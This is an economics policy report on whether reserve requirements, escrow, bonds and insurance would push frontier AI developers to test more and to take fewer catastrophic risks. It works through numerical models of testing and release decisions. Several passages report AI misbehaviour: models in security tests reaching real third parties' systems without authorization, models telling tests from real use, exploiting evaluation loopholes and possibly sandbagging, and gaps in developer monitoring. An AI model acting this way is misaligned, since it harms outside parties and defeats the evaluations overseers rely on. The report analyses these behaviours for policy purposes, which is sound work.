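# Whether financial reserve requirements can make AI developers invest in safety testing

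## Why developers may test too little, and what a reserve requirement is

A reserve requirement is a rule that a company must hold at least a set sum of money, R, that courts can seize to pay for harm the company causes. Governments already impose similar rules on many risky trades. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) lists the transport of hazardous waste, home building, pesticide application, insurance and banking. An AI version would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its supporters hope that a developer with more of its own money at stake will test more before it releases a model, and will release less dangerous models.

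AI developers may test too little because part of the harm from an AI system falls on people who never dealt with its developer. A company can also lose only what it owns, which may be far less than the harm. Outsiders can't see how well a developer tested or how much danger it accepted, so a regulator cannot simply order the right amount of either.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an accident would cost $10 billion and that its probability is 0.1·exp(−x/10) if the developer spends x million dollars on testing. With no testing, the probability is 10%. The first $10 million lowers it to about 3.7%, and the next $10 million to about 1.4%. Each further million reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, but the reduction stays above $1 million until spending reaches about $46 million.

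### Who bears the loss

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. AI developers have already caused some externalities, though small ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models taking security tests gained unauthorized access to the computer systems of real third parties, who had no part in the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

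The case for a reserve depends on harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack on a hospital that never bought the model. A customer who suspects that a seller could not pay for a defect can offer less or buy elsewhere, but a stranger has no price to bargain over. Shavell concludes that minimum asset rules generally do more harm than good where the only victims are customers.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the usual way to make the company bear such costs. A developer held liable for a blackout that its model set off must compensate the households and firms that lost power. Strict liability applies even if the developer was careful, while negligence applies only if it took less care than the law requires. In a negligence case, the court must therefore decide after the fact how much testing would have been enough.

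Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. Someone who invested $50 million in an AI laboratory loses at most $50 million, even if the laboratory's model does $10 billion of damage. The company itself may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it is liable for. A start-up with $1 billion in assets could pay for at most a tenth of that $10 billion, and the victims would bear the rest.

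*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this affects incentives. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it will pay $30,000 in either case. The same reasoning applies to the start-up. Raising its testing budget from $30 million to $40 million would cut the expected harm (the probability of the accident times its cost) from about $50 million to about $18 million. Society would therefore avoid about $32 million in expected harm for $10 million of testing. But the start-up's own expected loss would fall only from about $5 million to about $1.8 million, so on purely financial grounds it would not spend the extra $10 million.

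Moral hazard is a further reason for taking too little care: someone else bears part of the loss and cannot see the care taken. A developer whose insurer pays for cyber damage, and cannot tell a thorough test from a hurried one, saves money by hurrying. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds the prospect of a government bailout, which also caps what a company expects to lose. (Trout works at an AI insurer.)

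### Two hidden choices

A developer makes two decisions that outsiders cannot easily observe. The first is how much to test. Testing here means any spending before release that makes harm less likely or reveals whether a model is dangerous. The second is how dangerous a system to build or release, which this report calls the risk choice.

Law-and-economics scholars similarly distinguish care from activity. Trout illustrates this with driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. Shavell's 1986 paper has an example closer to AI. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, when perhaps it should not build one at all. It might also spend too little on running the plant safely. A rule that made the utility spend enough on safety would not stop it from building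 the plant.

In the running example, x is testing, while the risk choice determines the 10% chance of an accident before any testing and the $10 billion cost. A developer might double its testing from $10 million to $20 million but use the added confidence to release a more powerful system, with a 30% chance of an accident before testing. The probability of an accident would then rise from 3.7% to 4.1%, but someone who looked only at the testing budget would count this as progress. They would make the opposite mistake if the developer stopped testing but released a much less dangerous system, with an untested chance of 3%, because the probability of an accident would fall from 3.7% to 3%.

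A reserve may give a developer a reason to make accidents less likely but little reason to choose a system with a smaller worst case. If the developer can lose at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs the world $10 billion or $100 billion, so the reserve gives it no reason to prefer a system that risks only the smaller accident.

The two choices are also linked, because testing is how a developer learns what it is about to release. A company that skips a test for dangerous abilities saves money, but it also accepts a level of risk without knowing how high it is.

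### What outsiders can see of testing

If a regulator could observe how well a developer tests, it could simply require good testing, and there would be much less reason to work through the developer's finances. Recent attempts by outsiders to check one company's safety case show that regulators are far from being able to do this.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, released in August 2026, explains at length why the company considers catastrophic harm from its models unlikely. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developer did not intend. Their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they called the review relatively lightweight.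 Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly rated the risk as low. They credited this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator with only that version would have thought better of the monitoring than they did. The reviewers themselves had only the company's account of its tests to rely on.

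More access helps reviewers, but it doesn't resolve every disagreement. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November review that covers AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. So a well-informed reviewer and the developer could still disagree about whether the models had crossed it. Other readers have less information. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends heavy redactions to METR's companion study of the pace of research, but accepts that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

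His reasons are worth taking seriously. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In response, the company has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to a Reuters story that ran as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Customer data and model architecture stay off limits, and developers still choose who reviews them. This is a real improvement on the terms of the October review, but one company agreed to it voluntarily, and a regulator could not yet rely on such arrangements across the industry.

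Developers do not always have an accurate picture of their own testing either. When Anthropic looked for cases of models reaching the internet during security tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) highlights an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. During that gap, Anthropic could have honestly but wrongly told an outside inspector that the filter was working.

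### Why a quota of tests would not settle quality

A legislature might respond by requiring an amount of testing it can measure, such as a thousand tests per model or a fixed share of the development budget spent on testing. An auditor could verify either one but would learn little about whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

Safety scores depend on details that a count of tests doesn't capture. Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that results can shift with the order of the answer options or a change from multiple-choice to open-ended questions (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model may also handle a user's first message well but give in by the fifth as the user gradually escalates. A thousand single-message questions would meet the quota but miss this failure. They would also be cheaper than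 a hundred long conversations, so a developer that wanted only to comply would choose them.

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may notice that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by Kumari, describes another possibility from the same report, that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers therefore gain little evidence from running more tests of a kind the model recognizes.

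There is also no agreed standard to write into the rule. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

A spending rule has the same weakness, because the x in the running example counts only money well spent. If half of a $20 million budget goes to tests that reveal nothing, the chance of an accident is 3.7%, rather than the 1.4% it would be if all the money were well spent. A quota can even encourage harmful testing. After its incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, because the tests themselves had become a source of harm. That sensible pause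 might have violated a strict quota.

### The forms a requirement can take

The main attraction of a reserve requirement is that it can be enforced without judging a developer's tests. An auditor who cannot assess the developer's evaluations can still check its bank balance, and the developer, who knows most about its own models, decides how to avoid losing the money. The strength of the incentive depends on the form of the financial backing, because the forms differ in who holds the money and in when, if ever, the developer loses it.

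| Form | Who holds the money | When the developer loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | The developer, among its other property | When a court enforces a judgment, if the assets still exist and other creditors have not taken them |
| Segregated reserve | The developer, in an account it may not spend from | When a judgment or settlement releases the account to victims |
| Escrow | An independent agent, usually a bank | When the conditions in the escrow agreement occur, such as a final court ruling |
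| Surety bond | The developer, while a surety company guarantees payment | It pays a fee at the start; after an accident the surety pays victims and claims the sum back |
| Letter of credit | The developer, while a bank promises to pay on demand | It pays a fee at the start; once someone presents the agreed documents, the bank pays and the developer owes the bank |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | It pays premiums whether or not an accident happens, and a deductible if one does |
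| Capital ratio | Nobody separately; owners must fund a minimum share of the company's assets with their own money, not debt | As losses of any kind eat into the owners' share |

Reserve requirements protect victims least when they leave the money mixed in with the rest of the business. A developer might meet a minimum-asset rule or a capital ratio with chips, data centers and the value of its models. The accident that leads to the claims could also destroy much of that value, if customers leave or a government orders the models offline. A segregated account is safer, although how well it protects the money from other creditors depends on its legal form. With escrow, a third party holds the money instead of the developer.

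Surety bonds and letters of credit let a developer keep using most of its cash, although the surety or bank may ask for collateral. The developer must repay whatever the surety or bank pays out, so it keeps its incentive to prevent accidents as long as it stays in business. If an accident bankrupts the developer, the surety or bank bears the loss, so both have a reason to examine the company closely beforehand. An insurer has the same reason, but normally cannot recover what it pays out from the developer. Shavell notes that the law often lets a company buy liability insurance or post a bond instead of holding the assets itself, treating the three as interchangeable.

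Escrow and full insurance are nearly equivalent for victims. Suppose the requirement is $1 billion and the accident has a 1% chance of happening. Victims would collect $1 billion under either arrangement. A developer with the sum in escrow loses $1 billion if the accident happens, so it has a strong reason to make the accident less likely. A developer with full insurance at a fair price pays a $10 million premium whether or not the accident happens, and loses nothing more if it does. It has a strong reason to reduce the risk only if its premium depends on how well it tests, which is as hard for the insurer to observe as for anyone else.

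Compensating victims and changing behavior are therefore separate aims. Shavell analyzes incentives and sets aside victims' ability to collect, which he treats as another rationale for the same rules. A fine paid to the treasury may make a developer more careful, but it gives the injured nothing. A public fund financed by taxpayers would compensate the injured without changing the developer's incentives. A $1 billion reserve against a $10 billion accident partly serves both aims. The developer may test a good deal more because of it, and if the accident happens anyway, the reserve covers a tenth of the losses.

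## How money at stake changes spending on testing

A reserve can encourage a developer to find and fix faults and to check whether a model is too dangerous to release. Spending on finding and fixing faults rises gradually with the size of the reserve. But a test that only informs the release decision is worth nothing to the developer until the reserve passes a certain size, which is larger for more profitable models.

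### Testing as a precaution

Shavell's 1986 paper on judgment-proof injurers contains the basic model. An injurer spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, by less with each further dollar. If the accident does harm H, the best x for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·H

An injurer under strict liability would choose the same x if it could pay for all the harm. If courts can seize only R, it minimizes a smaller sum:

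x + p(x)·min(R, H)

The term min(R, H) is the smaller of R and H. In both cases, spending more on care is worthwhile until the last dollar spent reduces expected losses by one dollar. With only R at stake, the injurer reaches that point after spending less.

In the running example, H is $10 billion and p(x) is 0.1·exp(−x/10), with money in millions. Another $1 million of testing lowers the probability by about 0.01·exp(−x/10), which saves the developer R times that amount. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for x gives

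x = 10·ln(R/100)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting this x back into p(x) leaves an accident probability of 10/R. If R is $100 million or less, the developer does not test at all, because even the first $1 million of testing would save it no more than $1 million.

| Money at stake (R) | Spending on testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
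| $100 million | None | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $1,000 million | $23 million | 1% | $100 million | $123 million |
| $10,000 million | $46 million | 0.1% | $10 million | $56 million |

A developer with $1 billion at stake spends half of what would be best for society on testing, which makes an accident ten times as likely as it would be at the best level of spending. Even so, the first $1 billion brings most of the benefit. Raising the stake from $100 million to $1 billion cuts the combined cost of testing and harm by $877 million, while raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion cuts that cost by only another $67 million. Neither figure includes the cost of holding the money.

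The developer's own expected payment to victims is $10 million in every row, because doubling the amount it would lose halves the chance of an accident. A bigger reserve therefore raises this developer's testing costs but not its expected damages.

These results assume that enough testing can bring the chance of an accident as close to zero as desired. Suppose instead that 2 percentage points of the original 10% chance come from faults that no test can find. A developer with $1 billion at stake would then spend about $21 million on testing and leave a 3% chance of an accident. With $10 billion at stake, it would spend about $44 million and still leave a 2.1% chance. A reserve can make a developer use the tests that exist, but it does not remove the risk from faults those tests miss.

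The table also assumes that a reserve requirement raises the amount at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) instead assumes that everyone's assets are fixed, so a requirement excludes those with too little and doesn't change how much care the rest take. Shavell contrasts this with a model by Pitchford (1995), in which a requirement leads owners to put more capital into the firm, and the firm then takes more care. Pitchford's assumption suits AI companies better, since they can raise money from investors. But a developer that already has $5 billion that courts could seize would spend $39 million on testing with or without a $1 billion requirement.

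Revenue can also add to the money at stake. Shavell notes that an injurer takes more care if the money it earns from the activity can still be seized after an accident. A developer with a $1 billion reserve and $500 million of retained profit would spend $27 million on testing, compared with $23 million if its owners had already taken the profit out.

The liability rule also matters. Under negligence, a developer that takes the care the law demands owes no damages, so a little more care can eliminate its liability. Shavell showed in 1986 that injurers therefore start to take full care before their assets are large enough to cover the harm. In the running example, suppose the law demands $46 million of testing. A developer that complies pays only that amount. A developer that does not comply minimizes its costs by spending 10·ln(R/100) on testing, and expects to pay another $10 million in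 damages. The two options cost the same when R is about $3.7 billion. Just below that figure, the developer spends $36 million and risks being found negligent. Just above it, the developer spends the full $46 million.

Under a negligence rule, a $3.7 billion reserve can achieve what takes a $10 billion reserve under strict liability. The advantage of negligence shrinks if courts find testing as hard to judge as regulators do.

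### When testing and damages come out of the same money

Shavell's models treat care as effort, like driving attentively, which does not reduce the money available for damages. Testing an AI model, however, costs money. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that when care costs money, an injurer that might go bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little. Suppose a company thinks it has a 50% chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt it. If the accident happens, any money the company has left will go to the victims, so each dollar it spends on testing costs the owners only 50 cents on average.

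*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) models a company with assets A that spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing an accident that takes its remaining assets. The company minimizes x + p(x)·(A − x). Each dollar of care effectively costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars, because it would lose that dollar anyway in an accident. But spending on care also leaves the company with less to lose, which weakens its incentive to spend more.

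When a catastrophe is as unlikely as in the running example, the two effects nearly cancel. A developer with $1 billion would spend $22.9 million, compared with $23.0 million in Shavell's version. Only developers with assets just above $10 billion would overspend, by at most about $10,000. Shavell likewise notes that the effect matters less when harm is less likely. The effect could matter for a small company that considers an accident quite likely, but it gives little reason to expect well-funded developers to test too much.

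In *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) call Beard's version a "one-pocket" model and Shavell's a "two-pocket" model. A segregated reserve is a second pocket because the developer cannot spend it on tests. If victims can reach only the reserve, Beard's effect disappears.

More worryingly, the same paper finds that an injurer that could not pay in full may spend nothing on precautions that make an accident less severe but not less likely. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening, and a $20 million system for shutting a model down quickly would cut the damage from $10 billion to $2 billion. The system would reduce expected harm by $80 million. A developer with a $1 billion reserve would gain nothing from it, because the developer would lose $1 billion either way. With $3 billion at stake, the developer would save $10 million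 in expected damages, which is still less than the system costs. It would pay for the system only with at least $4 billion at stake.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that an injurer may spend more than is socially best on preventing accidents and nothing on limiting the harm they cause. A regulator who saw a large testing budget might then miss that the developer had no plans for containing an accident.

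Requiring a company to keep a substantial sum that it cannot spend prevents it from avoiding liability by having too little money to be worth suing. Miceli and Segerson point out that nobody will sue a company whose remaining assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, so a company with very little money takes no care at all. A slightly richer one may spend its assets down until a suit is no longer worthwhile.

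### Testing as a source of information

Some tests do not make a model safer by themselves. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, for example, mainly helps the developer decide whether to release the model. The value of such a test depends on whether the developer would act on a bad result.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is dangerous with probability θ. Releasing the model earns π, which the owners keep whatever happens later. A dangerous model, once released, is certain to cause an accident costing more than R, so the developer loses R. A test that costs t reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous.

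A developer that releases the model untested expects to earn π − θR. A developer that tests, and releases only a safe model, expects (1 − θ)π − t. Testing is the better choice if

(1 − θ)π − t > π − θR

which simplifies to

R > π + t/θ

The term t/θ is the average cost of finding one dangerous model. If the test costs $20 million and one model in ten is dangerous, the developer spends $200 million on tests for each dangerous model it finds. It also gives up the $500 million it would have earned from that model, so the threshold is $700 million.

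With a reserve of $300 million, the developer would release even a model it knew to be dangerous, because it would earn $500 million and lose $300 million. Since a test would not change its decision, even a free one would be worthless to it. With $600 million at stake, the developer would withhold a model it knew to be dangerous, but testing costs too much to be worthwhile. It expects to earn $440 million by releasing the model untested and $430 million by testing first. With $1 billion at stake, it expects to earn only $400 million by releasing the model untested, which is less than the $430 million from testing first, so it tests.

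If the developer had to count the whole $10 billion of harm, it would readily test. A reserve of $700 million is enough to make it test, which seems encouraging because that is far less than the harm, although this threshold changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Condition for testing | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | R > π + t/θ | $700 million |
| Release earns $5 billion | R > π + t/θ | $5.2 billion |
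| Only 1% of such models are dangerous | R > π + t/θ | $2.5 billion |
| The test misses half of all dangerous models | R > π + 2t/θ | $900 million |
| A dangerous model causes an accident only half the time | R > 2(π + t/θ) | $1.4 billion |
| The developer can repair a dangerous model for $50 million | R > 50 + t/θ | $250 million |
| Courts can seize the profit as well as the reserve | R > t/θ | $200 million |

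Of these factors, profit causes the most difficulty for a fixed reserve requirement. A $1 billion reserve that leads a developer to invest in testing when a model earns $500 million no longer does so when the next model earns $5 billion. Halving the chance that a court imposes liability doubles the reserve needed, as does halving the chance of an accident.

Being able to repair a model makes a large difference because the developer no longer has to give up the whole profit when a test finds a fault. If red-teamers, people hired to attack a model before release, find a way around its safeguards, the developer can often patch the hole and launch a few weeks later. If tests show that the model's basic abilities are too dangerous, the developer may have to cancel the launch. A reserve of a few hundred million dollars would therefore tend to encourage developers to look for faults that are cheap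 to fix, but do little to encourage the tests most likely to stop a release.

Barring owners from taking out a model's profits while claims might still arise could be a cheaper alternative to a very large reserve (last row). The developer would then have no reason to release a model it knew to be dangerous. In this example, the restriction increases spending on testing as much as another $500 million of reserve would.

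### When a bad result becomes evidence

Under negligence, a developer's liability for a release depends on what it knew, unlike in the cases discussed so far. A record showing that the developer released a model despite a failed safety test is powerful evidence of carelessness. In the United States it may also support punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, the plaintiffs relied on Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981.

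A developer that never ran the test has no such record. Suppose a court would find an untested developer negligent only 40% of the time, because plaintiffs struggle to prove what a test would have shown. The developer's expected loss from releasing a dangerous model then falls from R to 0.4R, and the reserve needed to make the developer test rises from $700 million to $1.75 billion.

Test records can also hurt a developer that acted reasonably. A company that runs thousands of evaluations will have some alarming results on file for almost any model it releases, and a plaintiff's lawyer can pick out those results after an accident. The developer will treat this risk as part of the cost of testing. If one model in ten is dangerous, each $1 million the developer expects to lose this way raises the threshold by $10 million.

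The fear of punitive damages matters most for accidents of moderate size. After a $10 billion accident, compensation alone would use up a $1 billion reserve, so punitive damages could take nothing more from it. Whether the court found the developer negligent at all would still matter.

One answer is strict liability, under which a developer owes the same compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. The threshold then returns to $700 million. But bad test results could still lead to punitive damages, so strict liability does not remove the problem for smaller accidents.

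Another answer is to treat a failure to test as negligence in itself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on the ethics of AI agents, argues that developers have a duty to test extensively before deployment to avoid negligence. They should observe what a system does in different scenarios and how well it performs over short and long periods. If a court applied this duty, a developer would no longer benefit from having no test results. But, as with a quota of tests, a developer could choose tests that were unlikely to find anything bad.

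Lawmakers can also restrict the use of safety records in court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for certain reports that hospitals and doctors prepare in order to learn from errors. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but it does not cover tests run before one. A similar protection for AI tests would make honest testing less risky for the developer. But victims would find it harder to prove that a developer had knowingly released a dangerous model, which is the conduct that liability should punish most. This drawback is smaller under strict liability, where victims do not need the records to be compensated.

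### Requiring the test

A government could also make the test compulsory. This lowers the reserve needed but does not always remove the need for one. In the information example, a developer that must test anyway no longer has to recover the $200 million cost of finding a dangerous model. The reserve must still be large enough that the developer prefers to withhold a model that fails, so the threshold falls from $700 million to $500 million. If courts can seize the profit too, almost no further reserve is needed.

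Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a richer model. In it, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI system, and greater novelty brings more uncertainty about harm to others. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or first try it on a small group of users, called beta testing. In this version, even a tiny beta test reveals the harm exactly, and its only drawback is the delay. The developer then decides whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

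If the developer must pay for all harm, it makes the same choices society would. Limited liability distorts its decision about whether to test. In a January 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can lose at most its revenue. Before the test, it ignores the part of the worst outcomes that it could never pay for, so it may release a system that it ought to test. After a test, however, it still chooses as society would. If the harm turns out to exceed its revenue, it withdraws the system, because liability would take everything it earned and it would suffer its own share of the harm like everyone else.

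Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended compulsory testing combined with liability. When testing is cheap, the combination comes close to the best outcome even with limited liability, and developers do not need permission to release. The testing wastes some time on systems that are safe enough to release at once. Regulatory approval without liability did worse, because developers still chose to build systems that were too novel.

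By 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles had changed their recommendation. The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposes compulsory testing followed by regulatory approval. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must start with a beta test on a limited number of users. After the beta test, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a limited rollout.

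| Version | What developers decide | What a test reveals | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 and January 2024 | How novel to make the system, and when to release it | The exact harm | Compulsory testing plus liability |
| September 2024 | How novel to make the system, and when to release it | Part of the harm | Testing plus approval, with no guarantee of the best outcome |
| March 2025 and May 2026 | When to release a system that already exists | Part of the harm | Testing plus approval, which achieves the best outcome |

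The main reason for the change is disagreement about risk. The September 2024 revision by Guerreiro and colleagues contrasts neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, who has serious concerns about AI's effects on society, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Liability affects a developer through what it expects to pay, so an optimistic developer responds too weakly. In the information example, if society puts the chance of danger at 10% and the developer puts it at 2%, the developer would test only if it had $1.5 billion at stake. A developer certain that its model was safe would not pay for a test, however large its reserve.

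A government could try to correct for this optimism by taxing the expected harm before release, but to set the right tax it would need to know what the developer believes about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are, because pessimists would pay less tax. Approval avoids this problem because the regulator acts on its own estimate of the risk.

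The newer versions also assume that a test leaves some uncertainty, partly because some harms appear only in the long run. That uncertainty undermines the earlier argument for liability after a test. Suppose a model passes its tests but still has an 8% chance of causing the $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $800 million, more than the $500 million that release would earn. A developer with a $1 billion reserve expects to lose only $80 million, so it releases the model. It would withhold the model only if it had more than $6.25 billion at stake. In an appendix to the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability limited to revenue fails both before and after the beta test, even if the developer and society agree about the risks.

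Taxing expected harm works better in that appendix, but it can lead to too much testing when the test itself puts people at risk. If the developer's revenue is too small to pay the whole tax, exposing more users adds too little to what it pays, so it runs a larger beta test than it should.

The case for approval also has weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's beliefs about risk, so a regulator that acts on those beliefs is right by assumption. They also assume that everyone sees the results of the beta test, but a real regulator would often depend on tests the developer designed and ran. A developer with a large sum at stake has a reason to look for dangers that the required test does not cover. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can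 make developers pay.

A change in the question also explains some of the improvement between the September 2024 and March 2025 versions. In the March 2025 version by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer has already designed its system and no longer chooses how novel to make it. The later result therefore does not answer the 2023 objection that a developer facing only an approval process may set out to build something too risky.

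## How a reserve changes the risks a developer takes

A developer can test thoroughly and still release something too dangerous. Suppose it has a cautious and a bolder version of a model, and has already run every test that would help. The bolder version would earn an extra g, but with probability q it would cause an extreme outcome, meaning harm far larger than the developer's reserve. The owners keep g whatever happens, and the developer loses its reserve R if the disaster occurs. On purely financial grounds, it refuses the bolder version only if

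q·R ≥ g

To deter a developer from releasing a riskier version of a model, the reserve must be at least g/q, where g is the extra profit from that version and q is the probability that it causes harm. Suppose the riskier version would earn an extra $50 million and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Society expects to lose $1 billion, twenty times what the developer gains. A developer with a $1 billion reserve expects to lose only $10 million, so it releases the riskier version. The reserve would have to reach $5 billion to prevent the release.

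In the running example, where testing is the only thing the developer decides on, the first $1 billion of reserve brings most of the benefit. That is no longer true when the developer can also take the gamble.

| Reserve | Spending on testing | Bolder version | Expected harm from ordinary accidents | Expected harm from the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | Released | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
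| $1,000 million | $23 million | Released | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| $4,000 million | $37 million | Released | $25 million | $1,000 million |
| $5,000 million | $39 million | Withheld | $20 million | None |

Raising the reserve from $1 billion to $4 billion increases the testing budget by 60% and makes ordinary accidents a quarter as likely, but the developer still takes the gamble. Raising it to $5 billion stops the developer from taking the gamble, though it has little further effect on testing.

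Being first to release a new ability may be worth far more than $50 million. If it is worth $1 billion, the reserve must reach $100 billion, the full amount of the harm. Much of the developer's gain would come from rivals' sales and bring customers little they would not soon have had anyway, so society could still expect to lose almost $1 billion. If the gain is above $1 billion, no reserve is large enough, because compensation cannot exceed the harm. Only a ban or a penalty on top of compensation would then change the developer's choice.

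As with testing, the reserve must be larger to influence an optimistic developer. One that puts the chance of disaster at 0.2% when it is really 1% needs a $25 billion reserve to refuse the $50 million gamble. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues the prize tends to win the auction. If the argument is right, a reserve has the least effect on the companies at the frontier.

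### Harm beyond the reserve

As the example of the shutdown system showed, a reserve gives a developer no reason to make an accident less harmful if the damage would still exceed the reserve. It can also lead the developer to prevent a smaller accident instead of a larger one. Suppose a developer with a $1 billion reserve can spend $10 million to remove a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident. That saves it $20 million in expected damages, so it spends the money. For the same price, it could remove a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion accident. The developer declines, because this would save it only $5 million, even though it would be worth $500 million to society.

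The same applies to how widely a developer releases a model and what it lets customers do with it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that insured users may deploy agents in higher-stakes settings, and lists this separately from the risk that providers invest less in safety. A developer that can lose at most $1 billion has little financial reason to stop a customer from moving an agent from a job where a failure would cost $5 billion to one where it would cost $50 billion.

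Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, worked out what this means for asset requirements. They took Shavell's 2005 model, in which care makes an accident less likely, and changed one assumption. In their version the probability p is fixed, and care x reduces the size of the harm, h(x). An injurer under strict liability with assets y has two sensible options. It can take the best level of care for society, x*, and pay for the remaining harm, at an expected cost of x* + p·h(x*). Or it can take no care and lose everything in an accident, at an expected cost of p·y. It takes care only if

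y ≥ h(x*) + x*/p

For the shutdown system, the formula adds $2 billion of remaining harm to another $2 billion (the $20 million cost divided by 1%), giving the same $4 billion threshold as before. A developer with $3.9 billion spends nothing on limiting the harm, just like a developer with $100 million.

This sudden jump changes the policy advice. In Shavell's model, care rises smoothly with assets, so a company slightly too poor to pay for the harm still takes almost the right amount of care. He concluded that the requirement should always be lower than the harm, because society loses little by letting such companies operate. Kim and Koh found that the best requirement can be higher than the harm that remains when companies take care. It can even be right to exclude every company that would be judgment-proof.

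Their rule compares the expected harm from a company that takes no care with the average gain of the companies a requirement would admit. In the shutdown example, the expected harm without the system is $100 million (1% of $10 billion). Suppose companies' gains from entering the business are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and a company enters if its gain exceeds its expected loss.

| Largest possible gain | Best requirement | Reason |
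|---|---|---|
| $250 million | None | Even companies with no assets gain $125 million on average, more than the expected harm |
| $170 million | $3 billion | Companies with $3 billion enter only if they gain at least $30 million, so they gain $100 million on average |
| $150 million | $4 billion | Companies just below $4 billion gain $95 million on average, less than the expected harm |

A regulator who followed Shavell's advice, and knew that a careful company would cause $2 billion of harm, would set the requirement below $2 billion in all three cases.

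Both models treat assets as fixed, but an AI developer that can raise money might raise enough to meet a $4 billion requirement and then install the shutdown system. That possibility strengthens the case for such a rule. But a requirement set too low, at $3 billion for example, would tie up a great deal of money without getting the system installed.

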